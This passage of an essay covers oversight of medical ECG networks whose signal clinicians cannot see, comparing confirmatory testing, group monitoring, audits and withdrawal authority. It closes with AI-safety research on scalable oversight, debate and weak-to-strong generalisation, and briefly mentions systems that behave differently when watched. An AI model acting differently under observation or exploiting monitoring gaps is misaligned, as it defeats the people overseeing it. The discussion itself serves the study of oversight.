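How good a reason the patient needs seems to depend on what the AI's finding leads to. A doctor can tell someone with a flagged ECG that about one in six people with such a flag has a weak heart, and that a painless scan will show whether they do. If the scan finds a weak heart, the patient has an ordinary medical reason for treatment before it starts. Mary faces surgery without a test to confirm the finding first, though Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that their examples are extreme. The closest real case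 would be implanting a defibrillator in someone solely because the sudden-death network flagged their ECG, and the demand for a better reason is hard to dismiss in that case.

Even a patient who accepts a predicted risk as a reason is entitled to know that it matches how often the disease occurs in people with that prediction. EchoNext-Mini gave Boston patients an average risk of 40% for a condition that 16% of them had. Before Mary considers surgery, someone should have checked that about 92 of every 100 women with her score develop the cancer.

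All of these arguments rely on some kind of check. Bjerring and Busch assume that an expert could explain an ordinary test result if asked, and Cinà and colleagues assume in their example that the highlighted facts mean something to a doctor. Either assumption may fail when the signal is imperceptible. The arguments for reliability and validation require only that researchers can find out the right answer for enough patients.

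### Four forms of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They divide it into layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who look for problems across many cases, and people who enforce rules and contracts. They warn that a badly designed system can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

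Their medical example is software that looks for bleeding on a CT scan of the head. A radiologist corrects wrong reports, a safety officer looks for patterns in the errors, a committee can limit the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, and this radiologist has a good one, because the scan shows the bleeding. With an imperceptible signal that cue is missing, so more of the work falls to people who can compare the results of many patients. (The framework is a proposal. The team tried it out in four fields to see whether it was practical, and did not measure whether it reduced errors.)

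Hospitals and regulators have four main ways to oversee a network whose signal nobody can see:

| Form of oversight | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory test before treatment | False alarms in individual patients | Missed cases, and disease too early for the test to detect |
| Monitoring by patient group | Falling accuracy and unequal errors | Mistakes in single patients, and gaps between groups nobody compared |
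| Audit of the network | Shortcuts that someone suspects | Unsuspected shortcuts, and problems that arise later |
| Authority to withdraw it | None directly, but it limits the harm from known errors | Errors that nobody has found or reported |

Obermeyer favours the confirmatory test. He told Scientific American that "you don't have to believe the AI at all", because doctors can use a flag just to decide who should have further tests. In the earlier screening example, the Mayo network flagged 1,387 healthy people and missed 41 sick ones. If echocardiograms wrongly showed a weak heart in, say, 2% of healthy people, only about 28 of the 1,387 would go on to treatment they didn't need, but the test wouldn't help the 41 missed people because only those flagged would have it.

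Obermeyer's remark is a good rule for treatment but a less convincing one for testing, because someone has to trust the network enough to scan the people it flags instead of others. The rule is also hard to apply to sudden death, which he was discussing. He suggests following up a flag with traditional risk markers, but the main one is ejection fraction, and a doctor who required a low ejection fraction would dismiss the patients whose risk the network was supposed to detect better than the scan.

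Monitoring by group can take months to reveal a problem. Suppose 30% of flagged women who have a scan turn out to have a weak heart, and new ECG machines reduce this to 20%. A hospital would need about 290 scans of flagged women before the change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At ten scans a week, that would take more than six months after the new machines arrived. The hospital also has to compare the right groups. In Véliz and colleagues' example, a hospital that compared results by age, sex and race could miss the problem because it would show up only in a comparison by address.

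An audit can find a problem before the network affects any patient. Outside auditors can feed altered recordings to a commercial network and see how its output changes, but they can't examine its internal numbers if the company keeps them secret.

Authority to withdraw a network is useful only if the person who has it receives the monitoring results and knows beforehand which results would justify withdrawal. Those criteria have to allow for chance, because a hospital that made 20 separate comparisons each month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would expect one false alarm a month. Withdrawing a good network also harms patients whose disease it would have found, so it may be better to suspend it only for the affected group while someone investigates.

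How useful these measures are depends on what the network predicts. A doctor hardly needs to oversee predictions of sex or self-reported race, because the answer is already in the record and nobody treats a patient based on the prediction. It is more important to audit whether a diagnostic network uses the same information when it shouldn't.

All four forms of oversight can work for detecting a weak heart. The main gap is missed cases, and a hospital can close it only by scanning some of the people the network has cleared.

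Oversight of sudden-death predictions has to rely mostly on monitoring, which requires very large numbers of patients. To check that its flagged patients had the published death rate of 7.0% a year, rather than the 4.6% found with the standard ultrasound measure, a health service would have to follow about 800 of them for a year. The network flagged 2.2% of patients in Sweden. At that rate, finding 800 would mean analysing the ECGs of about 36,000 people, which few hospitals could do alone.

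For an "AI-ECG age", only indirect checks are possible, so a doctor shouldn't start treatment because of it.

### Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

AI-safety researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task, a more general version of this problem that they call scalable oversight. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

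Those judges could not see all the evidence either, but they could understand the passages that the debaters quoted from the story. Two programs arguing about a normal-looking ECG could point only to voltages that a cardiologist could not interpret. Debate might still help with the parts of a diagnosis that people can follow, such as whether a patient's symptoms fit.

Later work suggests that debate has limits even when judges can follow the argument. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. At the same gap between AI systems, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games.

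Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies whether a capable system can learn from a less capable teacher without copying its mistakes. In a 2023 study of that name, OpenAI researchers had small language models label examples, then trained larger models on those labels. The larger models usually did better than their teachers, but worse than when trained on correct labels.

The medical equivalent would be to train an ECG network on cardiologists' guesses about which hearts are weak. If the wrong guesses were random, the network could learn to do better than the cardiologists, although they would have trouble noticing. Suppose a share α of the ECGs they labelled "weak" came from healthy hearts, and a share β of those they labelled "healthy" came from weak ones. The AUC they measured would be

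measured AUC = ½ + (true AUC − ½)(1 − α − β)

With α = 30% and β = 10%, a network with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have an AUC of 0.74.

But cardiologists would make systematic mistakes. They would tend to label a weak heart as healthy when its ECG looked normal, and a network trained on those labels would probably learn to do the same. It would therefore miss the imperceptible signal that would have made it useful.

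EchoNext's developers avoided both problems by taking their labels from echocardiograms, which don't depend on what anyone can see in an ECG. Death records contain errors, but they provide similarly independent labels for sudden death. People who supervise an AI system that writes a long research argument often have no comparable source of right answers. Safety researchers also have to allow for systems that behave differently when watched, which isn't a concern with a fixed network that turns an ECG into a single number. Gaube and colleagues warn that correcting outputs as they appear may not be feasible for systems of several interacting models.

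Medicine could lose some of this advantage as doctors rely more on these networks. Doctors will mostly scan the people a network flags, and they will treat some patients before the predicted event can happen. The records used to train and test the next network will therefore contain fewer independent answers. Scanning a random sample of unflagged patients would still provide some, but it would find so few missed cases that hospitals would have to pool their results to learn much from them.
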